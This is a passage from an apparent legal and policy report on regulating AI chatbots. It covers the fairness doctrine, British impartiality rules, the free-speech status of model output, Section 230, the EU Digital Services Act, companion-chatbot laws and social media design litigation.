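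The stations warned that they would avoid controversy if they had to give free airtime after every attack or endorsement. The Court called this danger "at best speculative", but said it would reconsider if the doctrine turned out to reduce coverage.

### What the doctrine did to debate

The stations' warning made economic sense. Suppose an hour of political talk earns a station $1,000 in advertising, and an hour of music earns $800. If the station must give away half an hour for replies to each hour of talk, the talk earns $1,000 for an hour and a half of airtime, or about $667 an hour, so the station plays music instead. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, compare the duty to a tax on controversial speech.

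Campaigners learned to use the fairness doctrine to keep opponents' advertisements off the air. Before a California vote on a bottle-recycling scheme, the drinks industry prepared advertisements against it. The scheme's supporters wired 500 stations and demanded twice as much free time from any that ran them, and two-thirds of the stations turned the advertisements down (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998). The same paper, *"Chilling" the Internet?*, describes how allies of President Nixon challenged the licences of television stations owned by the *Washington Post*. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute finds that officials of both parties abused the doctrine.

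An FCC inquiry concluded in 1985 that the fairness doctrine discouraged the debate it was meant to promote. The inquiry relied mainly on testimony from broadcasters, who had an interest in the outcome. Congress passed a bill to make the doctrine law, but President Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC abolished the doctrine in August 1987. Dennis Patrick, the FCC chairman at the time, told Poynter (2025) that an aide had warned him of serious consequences on the way into the meeting.

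Hazlett and Sosa compared the formats of American radio stations before and after the fairness doctrine was repealed in 1987. News, talk and public affairs rose from 4.29% of AM formats in 1975 to 27.60% in 1995, and almost 21 percentage points of that rise came after the repeal. They take this as strong evidence that the doctrine had chilled debate.

It is good evidence that the repeal had an effect, but other changes contributed. Music listeners had moved to FM, which sounds better, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and satellites had made it cheap to distribute one talk show nationwide. On FM, where the same repeal applied, the share of informational formats rose only from 4.64% to 7.39% over the twenty years. The count also covers formats, not opinions, so it doesn't show whether listeners heard more than one side.

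Pienkny (2025), in *From the Dial to the Aisle*, finds that the number of talk stations nearly quintupled in the decade after the fairness doctrine was repealed in 1987, and that conservative hosts accounted for almost all the growth. To estimate the political effect, he compares counties by how much talk radio was likely to grow there, predicting more growth where people listened to less of it in 1980. The quarter of counties with the most predicted growth moved towards the Republicans by 4.1 percentage points in presidential elections, relative to the quarter with the least. The two groups had not been diverging in this way before the repeal. Amarasinghe and Raschky (2024), in *Competing for Attention*, used accidental overlaps between radio signals and found that counties more exposed to the host Rush Limbaugh later gave Donald Trump a higher share of the vote. Neither design can fully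 separate the effect of the repeal from that of the cheap satellite links that arrived around the same time.

So the doctrine probably did suppress political talk, and much of what it suppressed was one-sided. An AI company could avoid a similar duty even more easily than a radio station could, because its assistant can decline every question about politics and still be useful for everything else.

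### Newspapers and the internet

American courts never extended *Red Lion* to the press. A 1913 Florida law gave any candidate attacked by a newspaper the right to a free reply in equally prominent type. The *Miami Herald* refused to print one, and the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974).

The opinion, which Oregon State University's *Press Freedoms* reproduces in edited form, matters for AI because the Court took the best argument for the law seriously. That argument was that newspapers had become big businesses, most cities had lost their competing papers, and starting a new one was almost impossibly expensive. The Court accepted that there might be a good deal of truth in this, but still held that a government may not compel editors to publish what they would rather leave out, even if printing the reply costs them nothing, because choosing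 a newspaper's contents is itself protected.

A 1996 US law made it a crime to send minors "indecent" material online, and the government defended it with broadcasting precedents. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the US Supreme Court identified three grounds for the special treatment of broadcasting: its long history of regulation, the scarcity of frequencies, and its intrusion into the home. The Court found none of these online, where anyone with a phone line could publish and users seldom came across material by accident.

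### Impartiality in Britain

Britain still requires all licensed television and radio stations to present news with "due impartiality". The duty comes from the Communications Act 2003, which the media regulator, Ofcom, enforces through a code. National services must also apply this standard to other programmes about political controversy, while local radio must only avoid giving one side undue prominence in those programmes.

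Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) explain that "due" in "due impartiality" means appropriate to the subject and the programme. A broadcaster doesn't have to give every view equal time or represent every argument. It may criticise a government as long as it reflects other views where appropriate, and it decides how to reflect them.

In a 2025 consultation, Ofcom argued that impartial broadcast news is valuable because newspapers and social media are often partial, and that it builds trust in the whole sector. This argument has little to do with broadcast frequencies, so it could apply to AI assistants too, if a country wanted one kind of source that supporters of all parties could rely on.

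GB News has repeatedly tested the broadcasting rules. In February 2024 it let Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answer questions from a studio audience for a whole programme. Ofcom found that he had enjoyed a "mostly uncontested platform" before an election and fined the channel £100,000. GB News replied that it had planned similar programmes with other party leaders, and that Labour had put its own on hold when Ofcom announced the investigation. The High Court upheld the fine on 4 December 2026, 29 months after the election (RadioToday, *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine*, 2026). The judge said there was "no plan B" and thought the channel should have arranged an alternative.

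Ofcom had done worse in an earlier dispute with GB News. It had ruled against the channel for letting Conservative MPs read out news updates, but a judge quashed two of those decisions because the programmes were current affairs, not news. According to Tobitt of *Press Gazette*, Ofcom then withdrew three more decisions, dropped five investigations and gave up a plan to tighten the rule.

Other critics want Ofcom to be stricter. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, recounts that when MPs asked Ofcom's new chair, Ian Cheshire, about two prominent critics of its leniency, he replied that they should "set up a left-wing version of GB News". The FCC made roughly the same argument in 1985, when it decided that many competing stations would produce enough variety without a duty on each one.

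### Case E under a duty of balance

A British rule for chatbots would face a practical problem because an assistant gives millions of different answers in private, whereas everyone who watches a channel sees the same programme and anyone can record it and complain.

Sampling would solve part of this. An auditor could put matched questions to the assistant, such as the best case for and against a tax cut, and have reviewers mark which side each pair of answers favours. Suppose the assistant leans one way in 53% of cases. To tell this from an even split, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real lean, the auditor needs about

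(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,200 pairs.

A computer can collect those in an afternoon, but deciding what an even split should look like is much harder. Equal treatment seems fair on the right level of income tax, but it would be a serious fault on whether vaccines cause autism. British broadcasting rules allow for this difference by requiring "due" impartiality, though this also means that an official decides which questions are still open.

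An average can also mislead. An assistant that learns each user's politics and agrees with everyone will pass the audit with a perfect 50%, even though no user ever hears the other side. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, considers this the more likely danger. He expects personalised AI to produce narrower echo chambers than social media did, and criticises the EU's AI Act for concentrating on measurable risks that have little to do with public debate. An auditor would therefore need to compare the answers given to test accounts with different political histories.

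### A new kind of scarcity

In the United States, the crowded radio spectrum justified a duty of balance for broadcasters, but a similar duty for AI would need a different constitutional ground. An obvious one is the small number of frontier developers. Abiri notes that three or four global companies now dominate a public sphere that once had many local outlets. But in *Tornillo*, the Supreme Court rejected almost the same argument for newspapers, at a time when many American cities had only one.

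Computing power looks more like spectrum, because it is physical and there isn't enough for everyone who wants to train a frontier model. But one company's training run doesn't interfere with another's, and the supply of chips, unlike spectrum, can grow. The government also doesn't allocate chips so far, as it does frequencies. If it started to, or if it licensed frontier models as the MONITOR Act would, it could attach conditions as it does to a station's licence. A court would probably accept conditions about safety much more readily than conditions about opinion, because the reason for the licence would be danger rather than interference.

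Reach is the weakest of the three arguments. The best-selling newspapers reached huge audiences and kept their full protection. *Reno* also relied partly on the fact that users have to look for material online, and people likewise have to ask an assistant for its answers. This could change a little as companies build assistants into phones and search pages, where answers appear without a request.

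Cable television may be a better precedent than radio. In the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s, the Supreme Court let Congress make cable companies carry local stations, because a cable company controlled the only wire into most of its customers' homes and could cut off other speakers. The rule applied regardless of what the stations broadcast. By analogy, Congress might require the maker of a phone to let its owner choose a rival assistant. A user who disliked one assistant's slant could then easily switch to another, though the rule wouldn't make any assistant neutral.

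### Governments that already regulate what models say

President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" in July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing material such as the model's system prompt and test results, without handing over its weights. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

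The order avoids most constitutional problems because it uses the government's power as a customer. An agency can buy a neutral tool for its staff, just as it can choose its own textbooks. Constitutional problems begin if the condition also affects the product that everyone else uses. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require health charities to adopt its view on prostitution as a condition of funding, because the condition governed what they said outside the funded programme. A developer can sell the government a separate version, but changing the model for everybody may be cheaper. The order is also not very neutral itself, since it singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology to keep out of models.

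Officials can pressure companies without any rule. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. This resembles how politicians once used the fairness doctrine. The threat alone may persuade a company to make its chatbot avoid such questions.

China directly regulates the opinions expressed in model output. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. A provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

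The procedure resembles the conformity assessment of an infusion pump. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 categories of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The limit on the second set stops a provider from complying by refusing everything political, a form of avoidance that the fairness doctrine left open.

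China's system shows that a government can test a model's political answers before release if it is willing to define which answers are right. In Case E, the system would catch a slant against the government but not one in its favour. The measures don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they mostly don't apply to Cases B and F.

### Whose speech a chatbot's answer is

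The First Amendment would block an American version of the Chinese rules. How much other regulation it would block depends on whether an AI's output counts as speech. Courts have barely begun to address that question, and the judge in *Garcia* did not decide it.

A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny. The government must show a compelling interest and choose the means that restrict speech least. Most laws fail this test. If a chatbot's output isn't speech, a legislature needs only a rational basis for regulating it.

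In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that AI output should be protected as speech. They rely on the rights of the program's makers and users, and don't claim that the program itself has any. The makers decide through training what sort of answers it gives, much as an editor sets a newspaper's policy without writing every article. Users have a right to receive information and to use a tool to create their own speech. The Supreme Court has protected listeners when the speaker had no rights to assert, as in 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans notify the post office before they could receive Communist propaganda from abroad.

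Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that the First Amendment doesn't protect what AI models produce. Speech needs a speaker who means to communicate something, and a developer usually doesn't know what its model will produce for a given user. Because a model can generate an argument for any position, its output doesn't express anyone's position in particular. Salib accepts that a person who adopts an AI's text and publishes it is speaking. Until someone does so, he thinks, listeners' rights aren't enough to make the output protected speech, because people can learn something from almost any object. He also worries that if outputs were protected, strict scrutiny could apply to every law that tries to stop models from giving dangerous help.

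Salib is persuasive about a stray answer that no one at the company expected or wanted, but less so about behaviour that a developer plans in detail. Anthropic publishes a long document on how its model Claude should act and trains Claude to follow it, which looks a lot like editorial policy. The listener's interest is also stronger than Salib allows. A law that banned chatbots from criticising the president would plainly be censorship, even if no human had intended any particular criticism.

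In Case E, this awkwardly gives the most protection to a slant that the company chose on purpose, because it resembles a newspaper's editorial line. An accidental slant from the training data gets less protection, but the company can say that it never meant to favour anyone. A developer that claims the words as its own may also weaken its defence under Section 230, which protects services only from liability for what others provide.

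### What *Moody* decided

The closest Supreme Court ruling is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts, arguing that the platforms suppressed conservative views. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform that selects and arranges posts according to its own standards is engaged in expression, as the *Miami Herald* was. A state may not interfere with that expression merely to get a better balance of opinions.

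That reasoning makes an American duty of balance hard to defend, because a law requiring ChatGPT or Claude to be politically even-handed would probably rest on a justification the Court rejected in *Moody*.

The *Moody* majority, however, declined to decide whether free speech protects feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further in a separate opinion, asking whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves an AI to decide which posts are hateful. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit followed this reasoning and let most of a California law on addictive feeds stand, because whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on the facts about that algorithm. An AI company that wants *Moody*'s protection may therefore have to prove how much its staff shaped the AI's answers.

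### Deepfakes and compelled disclosure

Laws on AI-made election content have done badly in court. California banned deceptive AI content about candidates in the months around an election and required large labels on parodies. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. The label would have ruined his video by covering so much of it. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the law under the First Amendment and, under Section 230, a companion law for platforms. The judge could decide the case on the human author's rights without considering whether an AI can speak.

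Disclosure laws are more likely to survive a free speech challenge. Since *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government has usually been able to require a business to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. A notice that the user is talking to an AI easily meets that description. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to suspend a state law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the law partly as compelled speech.

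The lenient rule doesn't cover opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. The same court also blocked a requirement that online services assess whether their design could expose children to harmful content. Those assessments were confidential, though the state could ask to see them, so a court can block a reporting requirement even when the reports aren't public.

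### Which safety duties are exposed

These rulings affect frontier-safety bills unevenly.

| Duty | Exposure to a free-speech challenge | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights, keeping a means of shutdown, limiting training computation | Low | The law regulates how a company runs its machines |
| Reporting incidents and test results | Fairly low | The company states facts about its own product |
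| Publishing an assessment of catastrophic risk | Moderate | The company may have to give an opinion on a disputed subject |
| Refusing to help with weapons | Moderate | The rule depends on content, but the government's interest is very strong |
| Getting approval before release | High if outputs are speech | A licence to publish is a classic form of censorship |
| Giving politically balanced answers | Very high | *Tornillo* and *Moody* both stand in the way |

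Drafters can lower the risk in the third row by asking companies for their own safety plans and for factual measurements, such as whether a model helped testers complete more steps of a laboratory protocol. A law is much easier to challenge if it makes all developers take a position on a question they disagree on, such as whether AI threatens humanity.

A ban on help with weapons has a useful precedent in the Supreme Court's 2010 decision upholding a law against giving expert advice to terrorist organisations, even though the advice was speech. That law required the adviser to know who was receiving the help, and a chatbot usually lacks that information. In Case D, the plaintiffs can also cite *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant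 to help murderers, whereas OpenAI forbids that use.

Approval before release is the most legally uncertain requirement. In 1965 the Supreme Court reviewed a Maryland law that required distributors to submit films to a censor. It held that such a system needs a short deadline and quick access to a judge, and that the censor must prove that the film is unprotected. MONITOR would reverse that burden if the developer had to prove its model safe. The government's best answer is that it would examine what a model can do, such as break into a network, and not the ideas it expresses. A federal appeals court accepted a similar distinction in 2001, when it treated a program that unlocked DVDs as speech but let a judge ban its distribution because of what the program did. MONITOR would be much easier to defend in court if its criteria covered only dangerous capabilities and left out misinformation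 and bias.

The First Amendment hardly matters in cases B and F. A model that breaks into a company's computers uses text to do it, but that doesn't make the break-in protected speech, just as writing on a cheque doesn't protect a forger. When a developer's models work only on developing the next model, the government can limit that work without deciding what anyone may say or hear.

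## Platform law: immunity for user posts and duties to assess risk

A person defamed in a reader's letter can usually sue the newspaper that printed it. If the same words appear in a comment on a website, American law lets the victim sue the person who wrote them but not the website. The European Union and Britain protect websites less, and have added duties to assess and reduce the risks a service creates. Legislators designed both approaches for services that carry other people's words, but a chatbot mostly produces its own.

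### How Section 230 arose

In the early 1990s, an American online service was legally safer if it didn't look at what it carried. CompuServe offered a gossip newsletter about the news business, which an outside contractor uploaded without review. A competing newsletter sued CompuServe for defamation. In 1991 a federal judge compared CompuServe to a newsstand and dismissed the claim, because the company had no reason to know what the newsletter contained.

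Prodigy, a rival service that advertised itself to families, had content rules, software that screened for offensive words, and volunteers who could delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user of its bulletin board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. A New York judge ruled in 1995 that moderation had made Prodigy a publisher, responsible for what its users posted. (The firm's founder later went to prison for fraud.)

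Two members of Congress, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, objected that this punished the company that had tried to keep its boards clean. Their provision, which became Section 230 in 1996, bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. A second clause protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. The main exceptions are federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

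The courts then made the immunity wider than its text required. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the dead and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. At the worst point he received an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, which removed the first advertisement, but more appeared. Zeran argued that AOL was at least a distributor, like a bookshop, and that a distributor becomes liable once it knows about a defamatory item. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred this claim too. The court reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

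The economics support the court's worry. Suppose a post earns a forum a tenth of a cent in advertising, and one post in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend. The expected legal cost is

$50,000 ÷ 100,000 = $0.50 per post,

or 500 times what the post earns. No forum could survive on those terms, even if it won every case. Defenders of Section 230 therefore credit it with making review sites, Wikipedia and social media possible.

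Critics of this immunity point to cases like Matthew Herrick's. A former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and more than 1,000 men came to his home and workplace expecting sex. Grindr did little in response to dozens of complaints, and in 2019 an appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company. But narrowing the immunity has drawbacks too. In 2018 Congress removed it for some claims about sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its personals section within days. The law also added a criminal provision, and three years later federal auditors found that prosecutors had used it only once.

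### Where a chatbot falls outside the immunity

Under the test courts usually apply, a defendant is immune only if it is an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else provided that information.

Consider again the painkiller advice, that twice the safe dose is fine, in four settings:

- **A forum carries it.** A user wrote the post, so the forum is immune.
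- **A search engine shows it in a preview.** The search engine is immune too, even if its software garbles the text. In 2016 an appeals court protected Google after an automated preview ran together fragments of two court cases, so that a man appeared to be accused of indecency with a child.
- **An assistant quotes the post and links to it.** The words are still the user's, so the company has a good argument for immunity.
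- **An assistant composes the advice itself.** The company still runs an online service, and the claim may still treat it as a publisher, but nobody else provided the information. The immunity fails at the third question.

Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider, so a company that helps create content can lose its immunity for it. A housing site lost part of its protection this way in 2008 because it had required users to state their sex and whether they had children, and then matched them by their answers.

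The lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that Section 230 should cover ChatGPT because it learned from other people's writing and produces nothing until a user asks. But a newspaper columnist who learned from other people's writing and answers readers' questions is still the author of the column. Miers's argument is stronger when the harmful content comes from the prompt, for example when a user types a lie about a neighbour and asks ChatGPT to improve the English. Character.AI is a mixed case because users write many of the character descriptions, while the company's model produces the replies.

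Cox and Wyden both said in 2023 that their law doesn't protect the output of generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch took a similar view that February at the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendation of Islamic State videos. He remarked that an AI that writes poetry or polemics does more than select and digest other people's content, and so isn't protected. What legislators say decades after passing a law doesn't bind a court, and Gorsuch's remark isn't a precedent because the Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

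According to Stan, courts had rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots by June 2026. Some companies have not raised this defence. Character.AI's motion to dismiss *Garcia* relied on the First Amendment, and OpenAI won a Georgia defamation case in 2025 under ordinary defamation law.

The courts disagree more about software that recommends what others wrote. A ten-year-old girl died attempting a choking "challenge" after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't apply. In 2025 another appeals court took the opposite view of Facebook's algorithm. The split matters for assistants that choose web pages, products or videos for their users without writing much themselves.

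In 2023, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230. That December, Ted Cruz blocked Hawley's attempt to pass it without a vote. Courts already seem to think that Section 230 doesn't protect chatbot output, so the bill would mostly have confirmed their view. But it would also have removed immunity whenever the conduct behind a claim involved a service's use or provision of generative AI. A forum might then have been liable for a user's defamatory post because the forum's AI tool had translated it. In December 2025, Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 altogether after two years.

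### Supervision under the Digital Services Act

European law never gave platforms an immunity as wide as the one in *Zeran*. A service that stores users' posts loses its protection if it knows that a post is illegal and doesn't act quickly, which is roughly the rule Zeran asked for. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) keeps this rule and adds supervision of the largest services.

An online platform or search engine comes under the DSA's strictest rules once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the European Commission has designated it. Within four months of designation, it must complete its first assessment of systemic risks. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The DSA lists four groups of risks: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to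 elections and public debate, and harm to public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must then reduce the risks it finds, for example by changing its platform's design or recommendation system. It must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance each year, publish the results, and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

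A duty to assess risk is more flexible than a list of banned features, but the company writes the assessment and has an obvious reason to describe its risks as manageable. The regulator also needs a long time to prove that a safeguard is inadequate. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers. These are easier to establish than a failure to protect public debate. In February 2026 the Commission addressed design more directly when it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications were addictive and broke the DSA.

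The American government considers some of this censorship. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa restrictions on five people it accused of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress opinions (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the DSA.

ChatGPT does not fit neatly into the DSA's categories. The law defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, but a chatbot replies to one person. ChatGPT can, however, answer queries by searching the web, which is how the law describes a search engine. OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold for designation. In early 2026 the Commission was still examining whether to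 designate it.

If a designation covered only the search function, the provider's duties would depend on whether the assistant had searched the web, which users hardly notice. ChatGPT might answer a question about suicide from a web search in one conversation and from its training in the next, and the provider would have to assess the risks of only the first kind of answer. Designating the whole assistant would make more sense, although the definition of a search engine makes that harder to defend in court.

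The DSA can also apply to a chatbot through the platform that contains it. In January 2026, after X's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service. A company with a capable model but no large platform would not have had to make that assessment under the DSA.

Abiri thinks the DSA suits generative AI better than the AI Act does, because it was written with online media in mind. The two laws also overlap. The AI Act's introductory text says that a model built into a very large platform should normally be presumed to meet the Act's systemic-risk duties if the platform handles the risks under the DSA. This saves a company from assessing the same election risk twice. The presumption doesn't apply where the model creates significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover,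 which probably include help with biological weapons.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to services of any size that let users share content with one another or search the web. All of them must assess the risk of illegal content, and those that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children. The strictest rules apply to content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which services must keep children from seeing.

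| | Section 230 | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic approach | Immunity for what others post | Conditional immunity, plus risk duties for the largest services | Duties to assess and reduce risk |
| Size threshold | None | 45 million monthly EU users for the risk duties | None for the basic duties; 3 to 34 million UK users for extra ones, depending on the type of service |
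| Outside check | None | Yearly independent audit | Ofcom can order an expert report |
| Maximum fine | None | 6% of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Way in for chatbots | Quoting other people's words | Web search, or being part of a large platform | Web search, shared content or pornography |

Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers sites where users create and share chatbots, assistants that search several websites, and tools that generate pornography. In 2025 it fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site £50,000 for not checking users' ages. But a chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share anything could fall outside the Act, even if many children used it. In February 2026 the government promised to make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content.

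An illegal-content duty would still leave out a lot of harmful content. It would cover encouraging suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not agreeing with a lonely 15-year-old that nobody understands him. The separate duties to children come closer to addressing that kind of harm.

### Laws on companion chatbots

American states have written narrower laws for chatbots that act as friends or partners. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

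California's law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but not ordinary customer-service bots. Operators must publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images. Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm.

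Washington and Oregon passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026. Washington's shortens the interval between reminders to an hour for minors and bans some manipulative ways of keeping them in a conversation. A Chinese draft from December 2025 went further than any of the American laws by requiring a human to take over when a user expresses an intention to commit suicide.

Congress has moved more slowly. In December 2025 a House subcommittee approved the SAFE Bots Act, which would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals such as therapists and require them to tell minors that they are AI. Lau and colleagues also describe a letter that month in which 42 state and territorial attorneys general demanded safety tests, independent audits, incident reports and warning labels from 13 chatbot companies by 16 January 2026. These demands went further than most of the statutes, but the letter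 created no legal duties.

These laws are easy to comply with and would probably survive a constitutional challenge, but I doubt they would have prevented many of the deaths in the current suits. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening never sees a reminder that appears after three hours. A referral to a crisis line also does little if the conversation then continues as before, as seems to have happened in *Raine*.

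### From a speed filter to a jury trial

Plaintiffs found a way around Section 230 by suing over how social media works instead of what people post on it. In one case, three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their speeding car left the road and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that showed the phone's speed, and it recorded 123 miles per hour. Parents sued Snap, saying the company knew its users believed the app would reward them for passing 100.

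In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let the parents sue. Their claim did not treat Snap as a publisher, because Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product by removing the speed filter, without changing or deleting any user's message. The claim over the filter therefore fell outside the immunity at the second question of the three-question test, whereas claims over a chatbot's own answers fall outside it at the third.

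Herrick had made a design argument against Grindr two years earlier and lost, because his harm came from profiles that another user wrote. Most social media features fall between these two cases. Infinite scroll is a design choice, but it keeps users awake only if the posts interest them. Lawyers for young users nevertheless built thousands of lawsuits on such features.

One of them reached a jury in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as K.G.M. or Kaley, had started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. She blamed the apps for her depression, anxiety and distorted view of her body. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had refused to dismiss the case in November 2025. The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial* explains that Kuhl distinguished features for publishing content, which Section 230 might protect, from features such as notification timing and the lack of useful parental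 controls, which it might not.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports an award of $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta 70% responsible. Snap and TikTok had settled before trial, according to Tech Brew's *What will social media look like in the future?* (2026).

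Six million dollars is trivial for Meta or Google. But this was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides to estimate what the others are worth, and about 1,600 plaintiffs have similar claims in California. If each won the same amount, the total would be

1,600 × $6 million = $9.6 billion.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July. Eric Goldman, a law professor, lists several possible grounds for appeal in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. Product liability developed around physical goods and physical injuries, the plaintiff had earlier traumas that might explain her illness, and both the First Amendment and Section 230 may protect design choices. If the higher courts accept either the First Amendment or the Section 230 argument, much of the litigation could collapse. A second Los Angeles trial,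 over two teenagers with depression and eating disorders, ended in settlements by all four companies, with Snap settling last, on 2 November (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)).

### New Mexico and the states' settlement

New Mexico used consumer protection law instead. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe its apps were for children. In August a judge added $567 million to address the harm, bringing the total to $942 million (Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*). Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) compares this with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, a rate at which the company earns $942 million in less than six days. A $25 billion judgment followed in October, but it was for deceiving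 Facebook users about privacy, not for addictive design (PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever*, 2026).

The largest case began in 2023, when 29 states sued Meta, accusing it of trying to "entice, engage and ultimately ensnare" young users (CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion*). The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026. Meta settled on August 26, little more than a week into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

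Meta will pay at least $12 billion and up to $17.1 billion under its settlement, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). It must sort its users into children under 13, teenagers and adults within a year, offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised, and hide the number of likes by default. Users under 18 will have a limit of two hours a day that only a parent can change, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*). Meta can keep infinite scroll. An outside auditor will have access to staff, systems and raw data, but the states will probably have to keep its reports confidential.

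The last $5 billion or so of Meta's settlement depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. If they do, Meta tightens its own limits. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose particular rules on its competitors. TikTok then made a smaller deal of the same kind with Alabama. It pays $116.2 million at once and $183.8 million more if enough other states settle. Texas settled separately with Meta for $1 billion, and Florida called the main settlement "peanuts" and is still suing.

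Keller mainly objects that such deals let states obtain by contract what the First Amendment would stop them from imposing by law. Meta can waive its own rights, but the teenagers who lose access at midnight had no say. Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) adds that the age checks will affect every user, because a company can't identify minors without checking adults too. Supporters see the same terms as long-overdue protection. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, calls the settlement imperfect but welcomes its time limits, age checks and safer default settings.

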